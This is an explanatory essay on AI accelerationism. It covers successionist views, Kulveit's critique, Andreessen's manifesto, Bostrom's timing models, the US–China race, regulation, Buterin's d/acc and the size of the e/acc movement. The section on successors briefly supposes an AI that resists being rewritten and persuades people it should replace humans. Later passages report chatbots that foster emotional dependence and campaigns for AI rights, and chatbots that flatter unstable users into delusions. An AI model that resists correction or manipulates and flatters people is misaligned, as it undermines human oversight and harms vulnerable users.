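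The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes for what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people should gladly let it decide the future of life. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), an essay critical of these ideas, quotes him as hoping for "the kind that is above man as man is above rodents". Faggella also wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Yet his view gives him a reason to care which AI gets built, since "worthy" implies that some successors would be unworthy. An AI race that produced powerful machines with no moral value would be a disaster by his standard as well as by a humanist's.

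The founders of e/acc have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the living cells that our minds run on. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they argue that most of the universe's free energy is far from Earth, and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach it. They add that human intelligence would never have evolved if every earlier species had feared the new species that descended from it.

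Someone can have no allegiance to biology without wanting people to die, and machines could spread to other stars while humans kept living here. The comparison with evolution doesn't settle what we should do. Our ancestors' extinct relatives had no say in what happened to them, and they would have had good reason to object if they had been able to foresee it, even if we may be lucky that they couldn't.

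### Four claims about succession

People who defend succession often run four claims together:

- **Succession is inevitable.** This is a forecast, and someone can believe it while dreading the result.
- **Succession is permissible.** People would do nothing wrong by bringing it about or letting it happen, even if it made the world no better.
- **Succession is good if the successors are conscious.** Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to be them, as there is something it is like to taste coffee or be in pain.
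- **Succession is good in any case.** Greater intelligence, complexity or growth would be enough, even in a universe where nobody felt anything.

Sutton says outright that succession is inevitable, and his wish for voluntary change suggests that he thinks it permissible only if it is voluntary. The founders of e/acc seem to think it would be good, but they expect advanced machines to be conscious, so they don't have to say what they would think of machines that weren't. Land comes closest to welcoming succession under any conditions, although he would probably reject the word "good". The views of a few prominent writers don't show how many supporters of e/acc would accept human extinction.

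Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession would someday be desirable, then act as though they had shown that the forms we are likely to get by doing nothing would be desirable too. The first claim may well be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. The distant descendants of a wise and healthy civilisation might decide, after long reflection, to hand over control to minds they understood, whereas companies racing to release products could hand it over by accident.

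Sutton treats AI's inevitability as a reason to approve of it. In the summary of a talk, *The future of AI*, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". But death is also inevitable, and doctors still try to postpone it. Patel, who accepts all four parts of Sutton's argument, similarly argued that a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s still had reason to ask what kind of change was coming before supporting it.

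Sutton's forecast is less certain than he suggests. Countries have sometimes limited a technology without a world government, as when they agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. AI would be harder to limit, because it is far more profitable and those chemicals had substitutes. Sutton also gives no date, so even if succession is certain to happen eventually, we can still try to keep it from happening in the next twenty years.

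People who believe Sutton's argument already accept much of the case for fearing AI. They expect machines to surpass humans and take power, and they don't think anyone can prevent this. They differ from those who warn of catastrophe mainly in how they feel about the outcome.

### Whether minds matter whatever they are made of

The best argument for succession starts from a view most people accept on reflection, that pain matters because of how it feels to whoever is in pain, whatever their species. If an alien screamed when we burned her hand, we wouldn't need to check her species before we stopped. It is hard to see why the material of her brain should matter either. If surgeons replaced your brain cells one at a time with electronic parts that did exactly the same job, and you noticed no difference, it would be strange to say that your happiness had stopped counting at some point.

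If that is right, a machine with experiences like ours would matter as much as we do. We could also design machines that never got sick, didn't need to be cruel to one another and enjoyed their lives more than we enjoy ours. A planet's limited resources might support many more of these machines than people. A successionist can then argue that it would be selfish to keep the planet for ourselves. Sutton told Patel that humanity's record isn't "super good", and warned against feeling entitled to always do well because we were here first.

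A critic might answer that people don't need to be better than anyone else to have a claim on their own lives. If another family is happier than yours and would get more out of your house, they matter as much as you do, but they still aren't allowed to kill you and move in. If no species has special standing, we should give machines the consideration we give people, and we don't normally think that people may replace one another whenever the replacements would be happier. Faggella's comparison with rodents has the same problem, because adults understand vastly more than babies, and nobody concludes that adults may get rid of them.

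Some successionists would accept a less extreme position. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a forest far better than any existing one. The commenter would gladly replace many poorer forests with it, but not all of them, because variety is valuable too. This position avoids the mistake of filling the universe with whatever scores highest on a single measure. But people, unlike forests, can object to being replaced, and the comparison supports adding a new kind of mind to the world better than it supports removing the people already in it.

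### Successors that feel nothing or want something pointless

Someone willing to be replaced by happy machines should still want to know whether the machines would be happy. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean a being that behaves like a conscious person but has no experiences. If such machines replaced us, they might build cities and write symphonies that nobody would enjoy. Jezos and bayeslord say we needn't worry about this because zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious minds. They suppose that consciousness appears when intelligence passes a certain scale.

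Their reply doesn't work against strict zombies, machines that behave exactly like conscious ones but feel nothing. Such a machine would capture as much energy and make as many copies as a conscious one, so competition wouldn't favor either one. Perhaps the founders mean that consciousness makes a system more capable, so that an unconscious machine would fail at something a conscious one could do. That is possible, but nobody has shown it. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they enjoy winning. Asking an AI whether it is conscious won't settle the matter either, because a system trained on human writing can learn to talk about feelings whether or not it has them.

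A conscious successor might still devote itself to something worthless, such as covering the planet with paperclips, because greater intelligence needn't bring better goals. This idea is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Land rejects. He believes in a "Will-to-Think", a drive to reflect on everything, including one's own values. He argues that a mind that refused to examine its goals would be choosing stupidity, and would probably lose to one that examined them.

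*Book Review* argues that Land is partly right. Human values are too vague to apply to the whole universe until we have thought about and changed them, so we can't simply order an intelligent machine to serve our current values. It also rejects Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis for technical reasons. Still, a machine that examined its goals wouldn't necessarily adopt goals we would admire, and it might refuse to change its goals for the same reason it might resist people who tried to rewrite it.

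Kulveit warns against mistaking skill at persuasion for moral progress. An AI could argue persuasively that it deserved to replace humans and still be wrong. Some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign for AI rights, and he doubts that anyone would want those systems to run the future.

### Consent

Sutton says change should be voluntary, and few people alive today have agreed to be replaced. Kulveit thinks most people want their children to inherit the future, so he expects that succession would come about through force or trickery. He adds that the present generation has no right to make a decision this large for everyone who might be born later.

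Sutton's own argument makes it difficult for humanity to consent to being replaced. He starts from the fact that no organisation can decide how humanity should run the world, so none can agree to the replacement on humanity's behalf either. He could answer that individuals will decide for themselves. Some might merge with machines, others might have no children, and the rest could go on as before. Such a gradual change would wrong nobody who refused it, as long as the machines left them alone.

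In Sutton's account, though, the machines would have the resources and the power. Refusing succession would protect people only if the machines respected the refusal, and ensuring that they would is part of what researchers mean by alignment. Someone who wants succession to be voluntary therefore has the same reason as everyone else to solve that problem first.

Succession would also be permanent, because people who have died out can't change their minds. If humanity waits a century, it can still create successors. A century hardly matters on Sutton's timescale, which runs from the first dust to the age of designed minds. A successionist can reply that waiting has risks too, because a war or a plague might end civilisation before it created any successors. This is a fair point, but it supports delay for as long as delay lowers the total risk. How long that is is a practical question that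 admirers of humans and of machines could both try to answer.

### Kulveit's explanation of why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks successionism spreads because it makes people feel better. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument that it could be disastrous, which is uncomfortable because almost all of them want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will outdo human achievements, afraid of extinction, or anxious to be on the winning side of history. And they have grown up with the well-supported belief that technology usually improves life. In Kulveit's view, an idea that eases these tensions can spread whether or not it is true.

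Successionism eases all of them at once. If AI is our rightful heir, the people building it are heroes and the end of humanity is a good outcome. Kulveit thinks people assemble the idea from older ones, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against racism and the belief that history has a direction. The roboticist Hans Moravec supplied another when he called future machines our "mind children". Chatbots that claim to be conscious may also contribute, since they can win their users' sympathy. Kulveit acknowledges that less drastic beliefs have the same effect, such as the belief that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first.

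This is a plausible explanation for some people, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to show how many. He expects the pressure to be strongest among those closest to the development of AGI, which researchers could check by asking them. But even if successionism is more common in AI companies, the reason might be that people who already liked the idea were more likely to apply for jobs there. Land also doesn't fit the theory well, because he was a philosophy lecturer in the 1990s and wasn't building AI that he might feel guilty about.

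A successionist could answer that the cause of a belief doesn't show whether it is true. A reader commenting on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* makes this objection and points out that the fear of AI can be explained in a similar way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that part of that fear's appeal is the feeling of having a secret and momentous insight. If this doesn't refute warnings of disaster, neither does the comfort people find in successionism show that it is wrong.

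Kulveit replied that some beliefs spread because they are obviously useful, like the belief that you should stop at a red light, but that successionism doesn't help anyone predict or control anything. The ethics and long-range forecasting behind it are so difficult that a clever person can find deep-sounding reasons for nearly any conclusion, so people tend to settle on one that suits them. He also said that close to zero philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, but gave no count. He agreed that belief in AI catastrophe is a somewhat strange case too.

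His point about difficult subjects is a good reason for humility, but it applies to everyone who has a confident view of the far future. It is most useful as advice to believers. An engineer whose philosophy makes her own job the most important event since the origin of life could ask whether she would still find it convincing if she worked at a bank. If she would, she and her critics would still disagree about whether the machines would be conscious and whether anyone had agreed to be replaced.

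## The argument from lives saved, competition and freedom from control

Many accelerationists want AI sooner because they expect it to cure diseases and make people richer, fear that China will take the lead if America slows down, and distrust anyone who would have the power to hold AI back. They don't want machines to replace people. Investors and politicians usually defend this version of accelerationism, and someone can find one of these arguments convincing and the rest weak.

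### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is the best-known statement of this version, a long series of short declarations that mostly begin with "We believe". Andreessen argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, so he says lasting growth has to come from technology. He believes more technology can solve any material problem, and gives the Green Revolution in farming and the invention of vaccines as examples.

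The last century mostly supports Andreessen's argument. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, points to a chart of life expectancy on which two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward are only dips in a steep rise. But he disagrees with Andreessen about how such improvements happen. London's air is far cleaner than it was in the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering, because people noticed the damage and governments, scientists and companies set out to repair it. Governments and charities also paid for much of the research behind vaccines and the Green Revolution, which Andreessen himself uses as examples.

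Andreessen also believes that markets spread the gains widely. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces. He expects wages to rise with productivity, and he says that comparative advantage guarantees high employment however good machines become. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing takes time away from operating.

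This works because the surgeon can't copy herself. If a company could run another copy of an AI for a dollar an hour, nobody would pay a person much more than that to do the same job equally well. Comparative advantage would still leave people with something useful to do, but they might not be able to live on the pay. Andreessen can answer that people have wrongly predicted mass unemployment from machines for centuries. That record is good evidence about machines that replaced some human skills and left others scarce.

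Andreessen takes the idea of the "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land. Land thought capital was using humanity as a temporary host, whereas Andreessen says the machine "works for us". He wants the Earth's population to grow to 50 billion or more, which suggests he doesn't want people to be replaced. He still lists Land among his "patron saints", along with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, so readers who admire the same authors may want very different futures.

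Andreessen says his "enemies" are ideas, and he doesn't think the people who hold them are bad. These ideas include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, which is roughly the idea that we should hold back a new technology until we have good reason to think it is safe. He blames this principle for stopping the spread of nuclear power. That is probably his best example, because coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have. But a reactor accident leaves most of the world unharmed and able to learn from it, and people who fear AI think the worst AI accident would not.

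Meyer's main complaint is the title of his article, *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (2023). He has a point, because Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy with no fixed politics, then names socialism and "statism" among its enemies. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Marcus, who founded two AI companies, calls himself a techno-optimist too. He thinks reaching a good future takes work on the risks, and that Andreessen treats the people doing this work as the enemy.

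Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still promotes the essay. On 1 January 2026 it reissued a 2023 conversation in which its two founders answer questions about the essay (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), under the title *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

The manifesto's harshest claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". Most people distinguish between killing someone and failing to save them. Andreessen could reply that a person who blocks an ambulance is doing more than failing to help. But if he counts deaths caused by slowing AI, he also has to count those caused by rushing it. Adding one percentage point to the risk of human extinction kills 80 million people on average, so the argument depends on how many lives faster AI would save and how much it would raise that risk.

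### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and hurrying would bring it a year sooner. Hurrying would then save 60 million lives. If it also raised the chance of extinction by *p*, the expected loss would be *p* × 8 billion lives. The gain and the loss are equal when *p* is 60 million divided by 8 billion, so even if AI could do everything its admirers hope, getting it a year sooner would justify at most 0.75 percentage points of extra risk.

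Each of the other rows in this table changes one assumption:

| Assumption | Extra extinction risk that cancels out a year's gain |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and every life counts equally | 0.75 percentage points |
| The people saved live 10 more years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 |
| AI prevents only a tenth of deaths | 0.075 |
| A trillion future people count as well | 0.006 |

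The second row is measured in life-years. Most people who die in a given year are old, and if AI only postponed their deaths by a decade, it would save 600 million years of life, while extinction would destroy 320 billion. If AI stopped ageing altogether, the limit would return to 0.75 points, because the people saved and the people put at risk would have equally long lives ahead of them.

The third row may still be too optimistic at first, because a new drug has to go through trials, and then someone has to manufacture it and get it to patients. We could also slow down the most powerful general systems without slowing the programs that help chemists look for drugs, in which case fewer people would die because of the delay.

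The fourth row assumes that 8 billion people are born every 80 years for the next 10,000 years. Deaths from disease then hardly affect the answer, but other threats to humanity matter a lot. If engineered plagues and nuclear war carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and advanced AI would remove that risk, a year's delay would lower humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these dangers against those from AI and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who wanted to survive should be willing to gamble even more.

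Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes up with a far higher number. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since 170,000 people already die every day. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a young adult's rate of dying, the average person would live another 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

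(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The 97% and the 0.75% apply to different choices. In Bostrom's first model, we either launch superintelligence now or never have it, and without it we all die within a few decades anyway. But if we could launch it next year instead, dying this year would mean losing the 1,400 years as well. Someone could therefore accept a 50% risk rather than give up superintelligence forever, and still refuse an extra two percentage points of risk to have it a year earlier.

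The 97% also depends on an enormous medical benefit. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would fall to 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, it would fall to 44% if we valued each year of life 3% less than the one before, because distant centuries would then count for very little. Many people are also more cautious than a comparison of average lifespans suggests. As Bostrom says, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

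His later models ask how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In the simplest one, the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if we launch today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the part of the formula in square brackets is 1 or less, we should launch immediately. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is only eight months.

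However, the simplification behind m₀ overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If everyone had a 2.5% chance of dying each year, 200 million people would die next year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive are young and won't face a high risk of dying for decades. If we put the real death rate into the formula, and allow for a small rise as today's population ages, the best delay in the same example grows from eight months to about ten years.

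The formula's result also depends heavily on how much a delay would improve safety. If researchers reduced the risk by only 1% of its current size each year, the result would be to launch at once, whichever death rate is used. Nobody has measured how fast research reduces the risk. A person who expects a pause to achieve nothing can sincerely favour acceleration while believing that the danger is large.

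Unlike Andreessen, whose principle rules out a pause, Bostrom would move quickly until AGI exists and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety research will go fastest once developers have a finished system to test.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the paper in *Import AI 445* under a heading that says superintelligence could extend lives, "so we should go for it". The mathematician Olle Häggström was much less pleased with the paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and says he fears an AI catastrophe could kill him before he turns 65.

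The comparison with surgery is persuasive for a dying patient who chooses the operation, but superintelligence would affect everyone at once, including healthy people who had refused it. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to want it sooner than the young do, and he adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In his forum post introducing the paper, Bostrom says he set this subject aside for length and might never return to it, and that anyone who wants the best date all things considered would have to include it. An accelerationist can fairly point out that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

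### The race with China

Andreessen writes in the manifesto that technologically weak democracies lose to their autocratic rivals. Four months earlier, in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. American officials have since adopted this view. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and that July the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*.

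The argument is that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them, and that the world would be worse off if the Chinese government had the strongest AI than if America did. People who care about democracy have good reason to accept the second claim, because the Chinese state already censors its citizens and watches them closely, and AI could make both cheaper.

There is also decent evidence for the first step. Buterin (2025) notes in *d/acc* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for only $6 million, and Bostrom says the leader in AI is only a few months ahead. A long pause by one country could easily erase such a short lead. Bostrom also warns that a pause might push research into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, and that even campaigning for one could intensify the race by making governments notice how important AI is.

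But America could accept some restraint without losing its lead. China regulates AI too, and since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public. American governments have also limited sales of the best chips to China, which slows China without requiring anyone to develop AI faster. Washington hasn't always put the race first, though. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. It is hard to argue both that a few months' lead is vital and that China should be allowed to buy such chips, although supporters of the sales say they keep China dependent on American technology.

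People who worry about AI risk usually reply that a race is worth winning only if the winner can control what it builds. Suppose American caution would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10% but raise the chance that China gets ahead from 20% to 50%. Caution is then better if a Chinese lead would be less than a third as bad as a catastrophe. If caution instead reduced the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points, a Chinese lead would have to be less than 1/300 as bad. So two people who dislike the Chinese government equally can still disagree about racing because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

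The example assumes that a Chinese lead wouldn't bring the danger back. If Chinese companies would build the same systems just as carelessly, American caution alone would achieve little. This is a strong objection to the US slowing down alone, and a reason to want an agreement. Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were about equally advanced, both might suspend their largest training runs for a limited time and let inspectors check that the data centres were idle. He acknowledges that this could fail because either side might cheat or accuse the other of cheating.

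Buterin objects to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that America race ahead and then force China to accept limits. He thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of a single dominant power. If limits are necessary, he would rather they applied equally to everyone. He had already wondered in *My techno-optimism* whether enthusiasm for American military technology means relying entirely on every future American government to behave well.

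### Regulation and the concentration of power

Andreessen's list of enemies includes monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, which happens when companies bend the rules that govern them in their own favour. In his earlier essay he compared AI regulation to the American prohibition of alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it got rid of their legal competitors. He thought the Baptists of AI are the people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are executives who want a government licence that newcomers can't get.

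Vance made a similar point in Paris, saying that when a big company asks for safety rules, we should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Andreessen says Biden administration officials told him in a private meeting that they expected two or three large companies, working closely with the government, to control AI. If his account is accurate, his fear had a basis.

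There are other reasons to take the argument seriously. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, advised the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems. Rules also tend to burden small companies more than large ones. Paperwork that cost $2 million would take a fifth of a start-up's $10 million budget, but a negligible share of Google's.

The theory of capture predicts that large companies will welcome regulation, but in the biggest dispute over an AI law so far, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Anthropic gave it cautious support, and the governor vetoed it. Buterin disagreed with critics who said the bill threatened open-source AI, because the cost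 threshold was so high that even Meta's Llama 3 was probably exempt. A law with a high enough threshold can avoid burdening start-ups.

Buterin complained instead that the bill was too closely tied to the technology of its year. DeepSeek soon showed that a good model could cost far less than the bill's threshold, and new models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training models to running them. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their militaries from any safety law, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Bostrom adds that if a pause exempted national security, AI work could move from civilian companies to the military, which might be less open and have less democratic oversight. He also fears that enforcing a strict pause would require a control apparatus that might outlast the emergency.

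The most extreme version of this worry is that a government could use AI to control everybody. Buterin points out that even the worst dictators have needed many people to watch the public and fight their wars, and that some of those people refused. Software that interprets footage from every camera and robots that obey every order would let a dictator do without them. He fears that a five-person board could control an entire country, and that a regime with such tools might never fall.

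That is a good reason to distrust a state monopoly on AI, but it is also a reason to distrust companies racing to build the same tools. Only a few of them can afford the largest systems, and repealing every regulation wouldn't change that. In 2023 Buterin asked people on three social media platforms whether they would rather let one organisation monopolise a technology that was too dangerous for everyone to have, or delay it for ten years. An overwhelming majority chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. Buterin's followers aren't a cross-section of the public, but their answers show that people can hate centralised power and still prefer to slow down.

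### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed his own form of accelerationism, d/acc, in *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier for people to protect themselves than to attack others, without putting a central authority in charge. He gives Switzerland as a model, because its mountains helped a country with very little central power to survive among aggressive neighbours. He hopes good defensive technology could give everyone similar protection.

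He divides these technologies into four groups:

| Kind of defence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Physical | Satellite internet, local supplies of food and power, settlements on other planets |
| Biological | Air filters, virus-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Computer security | Protected chips in phones, stronger operating systems, proofs that let people confirm a fact about themselves without revealing who they are |
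| Information | Community Notes, which lets users of X correct misleading posts, and prediction markets |

A story in *d/acc*, set in 2042, shows how these would work together. A dangerous new virus appears, and within a day a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it. Filters in buildings already slow its spread. Sixty percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected, which is enough to end the pandemic in two months without any government orders.

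Buterin shares much of e/acc's impatience. He thinks American drug regulators are far too slow, and that people notice twenty deaths in a failed experiment while ignoring the many thousands who die waiting for a treatment. But he sees AI as a new kind of mind that might surpass our own, not just another invention, and he takes seriously the possibility that it will kill everyone. He also thinks e/acc has no answer if attacking is easier than defending. Spreading AI widely might then prevent a dictatorship for a while, but there would be a constant danger of catastrophe, or of somebody seizing power by promising protection.

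In AI, he wants developers to build tools that respond closely to a person's wishes, which he compares to "mecha suits for the human mind", and to avoid systems that act on their own for long periods. Eventually he would like people to join with machines through devices that connect to the brain. He worries that we would otherwise end up as pets, even of a kind AI.

Buterin's 2023 essay said little about slowing anything down. AI safety researchers objected that this approach might work if AGI were fifty years away, but that if it were three years away, air filters and better passwords wouldn't be ready in time. Buterin called this the most convincing criticism he received, and he answered it in a sequel with two proposals.

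The first is legal liability, which would let people sue for the harm an AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Liable users would then demand safe products from developers. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would extend liability to the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. He also suggests holding owners partly liable when an AI hacks their equipment, to give hospitals, laboratories and power companies a strong reason to improve their security.

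The second proposal is a "soft pause", which he would support only if liability seemed too weak. He wants the world to be able to cut its computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a chip into industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would stop working unless it received three signatures each week, one from each of three international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no ties to any military. The signatures would work for every machine or none, so the bodies couldn't exempt a favoured company or an army. Laptops and phones wouldn't have the chip.

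Until an emergency, developers could carry on almost as before. The signatories would withhold their approval if warning signs suggested that a nearly superintelligent AI was about to do something catastrophic. Buterin thinks a year of preparation in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. In December 2025, when commentators were debating a ban on new data centres, he again said that a pause button for a more critical moment would be more useful than a ban.

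The soft pause fits awkwardly with Buterin's distrust of central power, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by withholding its signature. It might do so because of a real warning, or because a government had pressured its officials. The plan would also fail if a large country made chips without the device. Buterin admits that both of his proposals have gaps, and that in five years a laptop may do what takes a supercomputer today, so he sees a pause as a way to gain time for better defences.

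It also isn't always clear what counts as a defence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. Research on how viruses spread can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Buterin accepts that some cases will be hard, but says we don't give up on freedom or equality just because people disagree about what they require.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises a more practical problem. Buterin hopes that people will build the right things partly because others admire them for it, and this culture would have to last long after its founders died. Religions, markets and democracy have outlasted their founders, but incentives often shape a culture more than ideals do. If offensive technology paid better in 2200, somebody would probably build it.

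## Who belongs, and how many there are

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) has no membership list, fees or elected leaders, so its size depends on who counts as a member. If only founders count, there were four. If following the best-known founder on Twitter is enough, there were about 67,000 in late 2023. If everyone who wouldn't slow AI down for the sake of safety rules counts, there may be tens of millions in the United States alone, though most of them have probably never heard of e/acc.

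### What counts as belonging

The label is the most visible sign of membership, but it is so easy to adopt that even a careful count of profiles would include people following a fashion as well as those with real conviction. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés describes the profiles that carried the label in late 2023. Many belonged to well-connected people in Silicon Valley, but many more belonged to ordinary users who perhaps hoped to be grouped with famous investors. She gives no total for either group.

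Attending the movement's events takes more effort. Its early meetings were on Twitter Spaces, a service for live audio conversations, and by late 2023 Verdon was also funding a party and selling merchandise. But people attend events for many reasons. The musician Grimes, for example, joined one of the online talks in March 2023 to warn the founders that they were frightening people and encouraging calls for regulation.

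Someone might also belong by working for a company that tries to speed up AI. Verdon's chip company, Extropic, is an obvious example. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, is another, although its staff mostly don't call themselves e/accs. But this definition is too broad, because it includes engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic who speed up AI every day even though they are afraid of it, or who may just need a job.

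The remaining group, people who agree with the movement but never use its name, is by far the largest and the hardest to count, because the total depends on which of the movement's views they must share. A doctor who wants AI to find new drugs sooner agrees with one part of the accelerationist case, but she may still want a government agency to test the most powerful systems.

### The circles around the label

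The founders met in the first months of the Covid pandemic, when Jezos and a handful of other Twitter users began talking late at night on Twitter Spaces. According to The New Atlantis, many of them worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble with their employers. Their audience was small at first. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* cites several 2022 tweets about the movement as examples of its "moderate virality", and the most popular of them had a little over 200 likes by spring 2023.

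Company founders came next. The New Atlantis names Notion co-founder Chris Prucha and Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee, whose companies make note-taking and customer-service software respectively, as well as Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former government official. It reports that e/acc had caught their attention and that "some" people on its list had added the label to their profiles, so the others were sympathisers at most.

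Investors gave the movement much of its reach. Andreessen and Tan both used the label in 2023, and a circle of podcasts about start-ups and investing also brought the movement an audience. Jezos and bayeslord appeared anonymously on one of these, Moment of Zen, to debate AI safety with the hosts and Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who takes the risks seriously. A headcount is a poor measure of the investors' influence, because Andreessen can pay for companies, publications and election campaigns but would count as only one person in a survey.

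The Reddit forum r/accelerate presents itself as a home for people who think other technology forums have filled up with decels. It doesn't welcome opponents of AI, and its moderators turn away some enthusiasts too. In 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*, a moderator said they had quietly banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. The moderator blamed chatbots that flatter unstable users.

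The bans show that enthusiasm alone isn't enough to stay on r/accelerate. They don't show how large the forum is or how common such delusions are among accelerationists, because nobody knows how many people the moderators checked. The forum also removes sceptics, so readers can't use it to estimate how many accelerationists have doubts.

Before e/acc existed, Twitter had left, right and "unconditional" accelerationists, who shortened their names to l/acc, r/acc and u/acc. By late 2023 e/acc had at least seven sub-labels, according to Santiago Cortés, and one user teasingly challenged others to "name 10 e/acc forks". Buterin's d/acc is the best-known relative, but someone who uses that label may want to slow the most dangerous systems. New labels can make a movement look larger without adding members.

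### What the figures measure

Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of people who use the label. The best evidence on their politics is an informal Twitter poll, reported by The New Atlantis, in which they split roughly evenly between left and right. That fits Tan's description of the movement as nonpartisan. However, people chose whether to answer, and they may have meant different things by "left". A libertarian who supports gay marriage and wants to abolish the income tax could reasonably pick either side.

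Surveys of the general public are much better, but they measure views on policy rather than membership. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports a Gallup survey from September 2025 in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. At most 20% disagreed, which puts the upper limit at roughly 54 million of the about 270 million adults in the United States. The number of accelerationists must be lower, because some of the 20% will have had no opinion.

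A similar share of Americans, 17%, wanted more use of AI in everyday life, according to a poll for the communications firm Edelman cited in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). This doesn't measure support for acceleration either, since someone could want AI in cancer research but not in their child's school. But both polls suggest that accelerationists are well outnumbered, even on a generous definition.

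| What was counted | Figure | Date and method |
|---|---|---|
| Founding accounts | 4 | May 2022, named in a newsletter |
| Likes on early tweets about e/acc | About 170 to just over 200 each | Tweets from 2022, likes as of spring 2023, from Know Your Meme |
| Followers of @BasedBeffJezos | 67,100 | Late 2023, from Santiago Cortés |
| Sub-labels within e/acc | At least 7 | Late 2023, from the same article |
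| Label users on the left and right | Roughly half each | 2023, informal Twitter poll |
| Label users who accept human extinction | Perhaps 15% | December 2023, unidentified surveys |
| US adults who would not accept slower AI for safety rules | At most 20% | September 2025, Gallup survey |
| Americans who want more AI in everyday life | 17% | November 2025, poll for Edelman |

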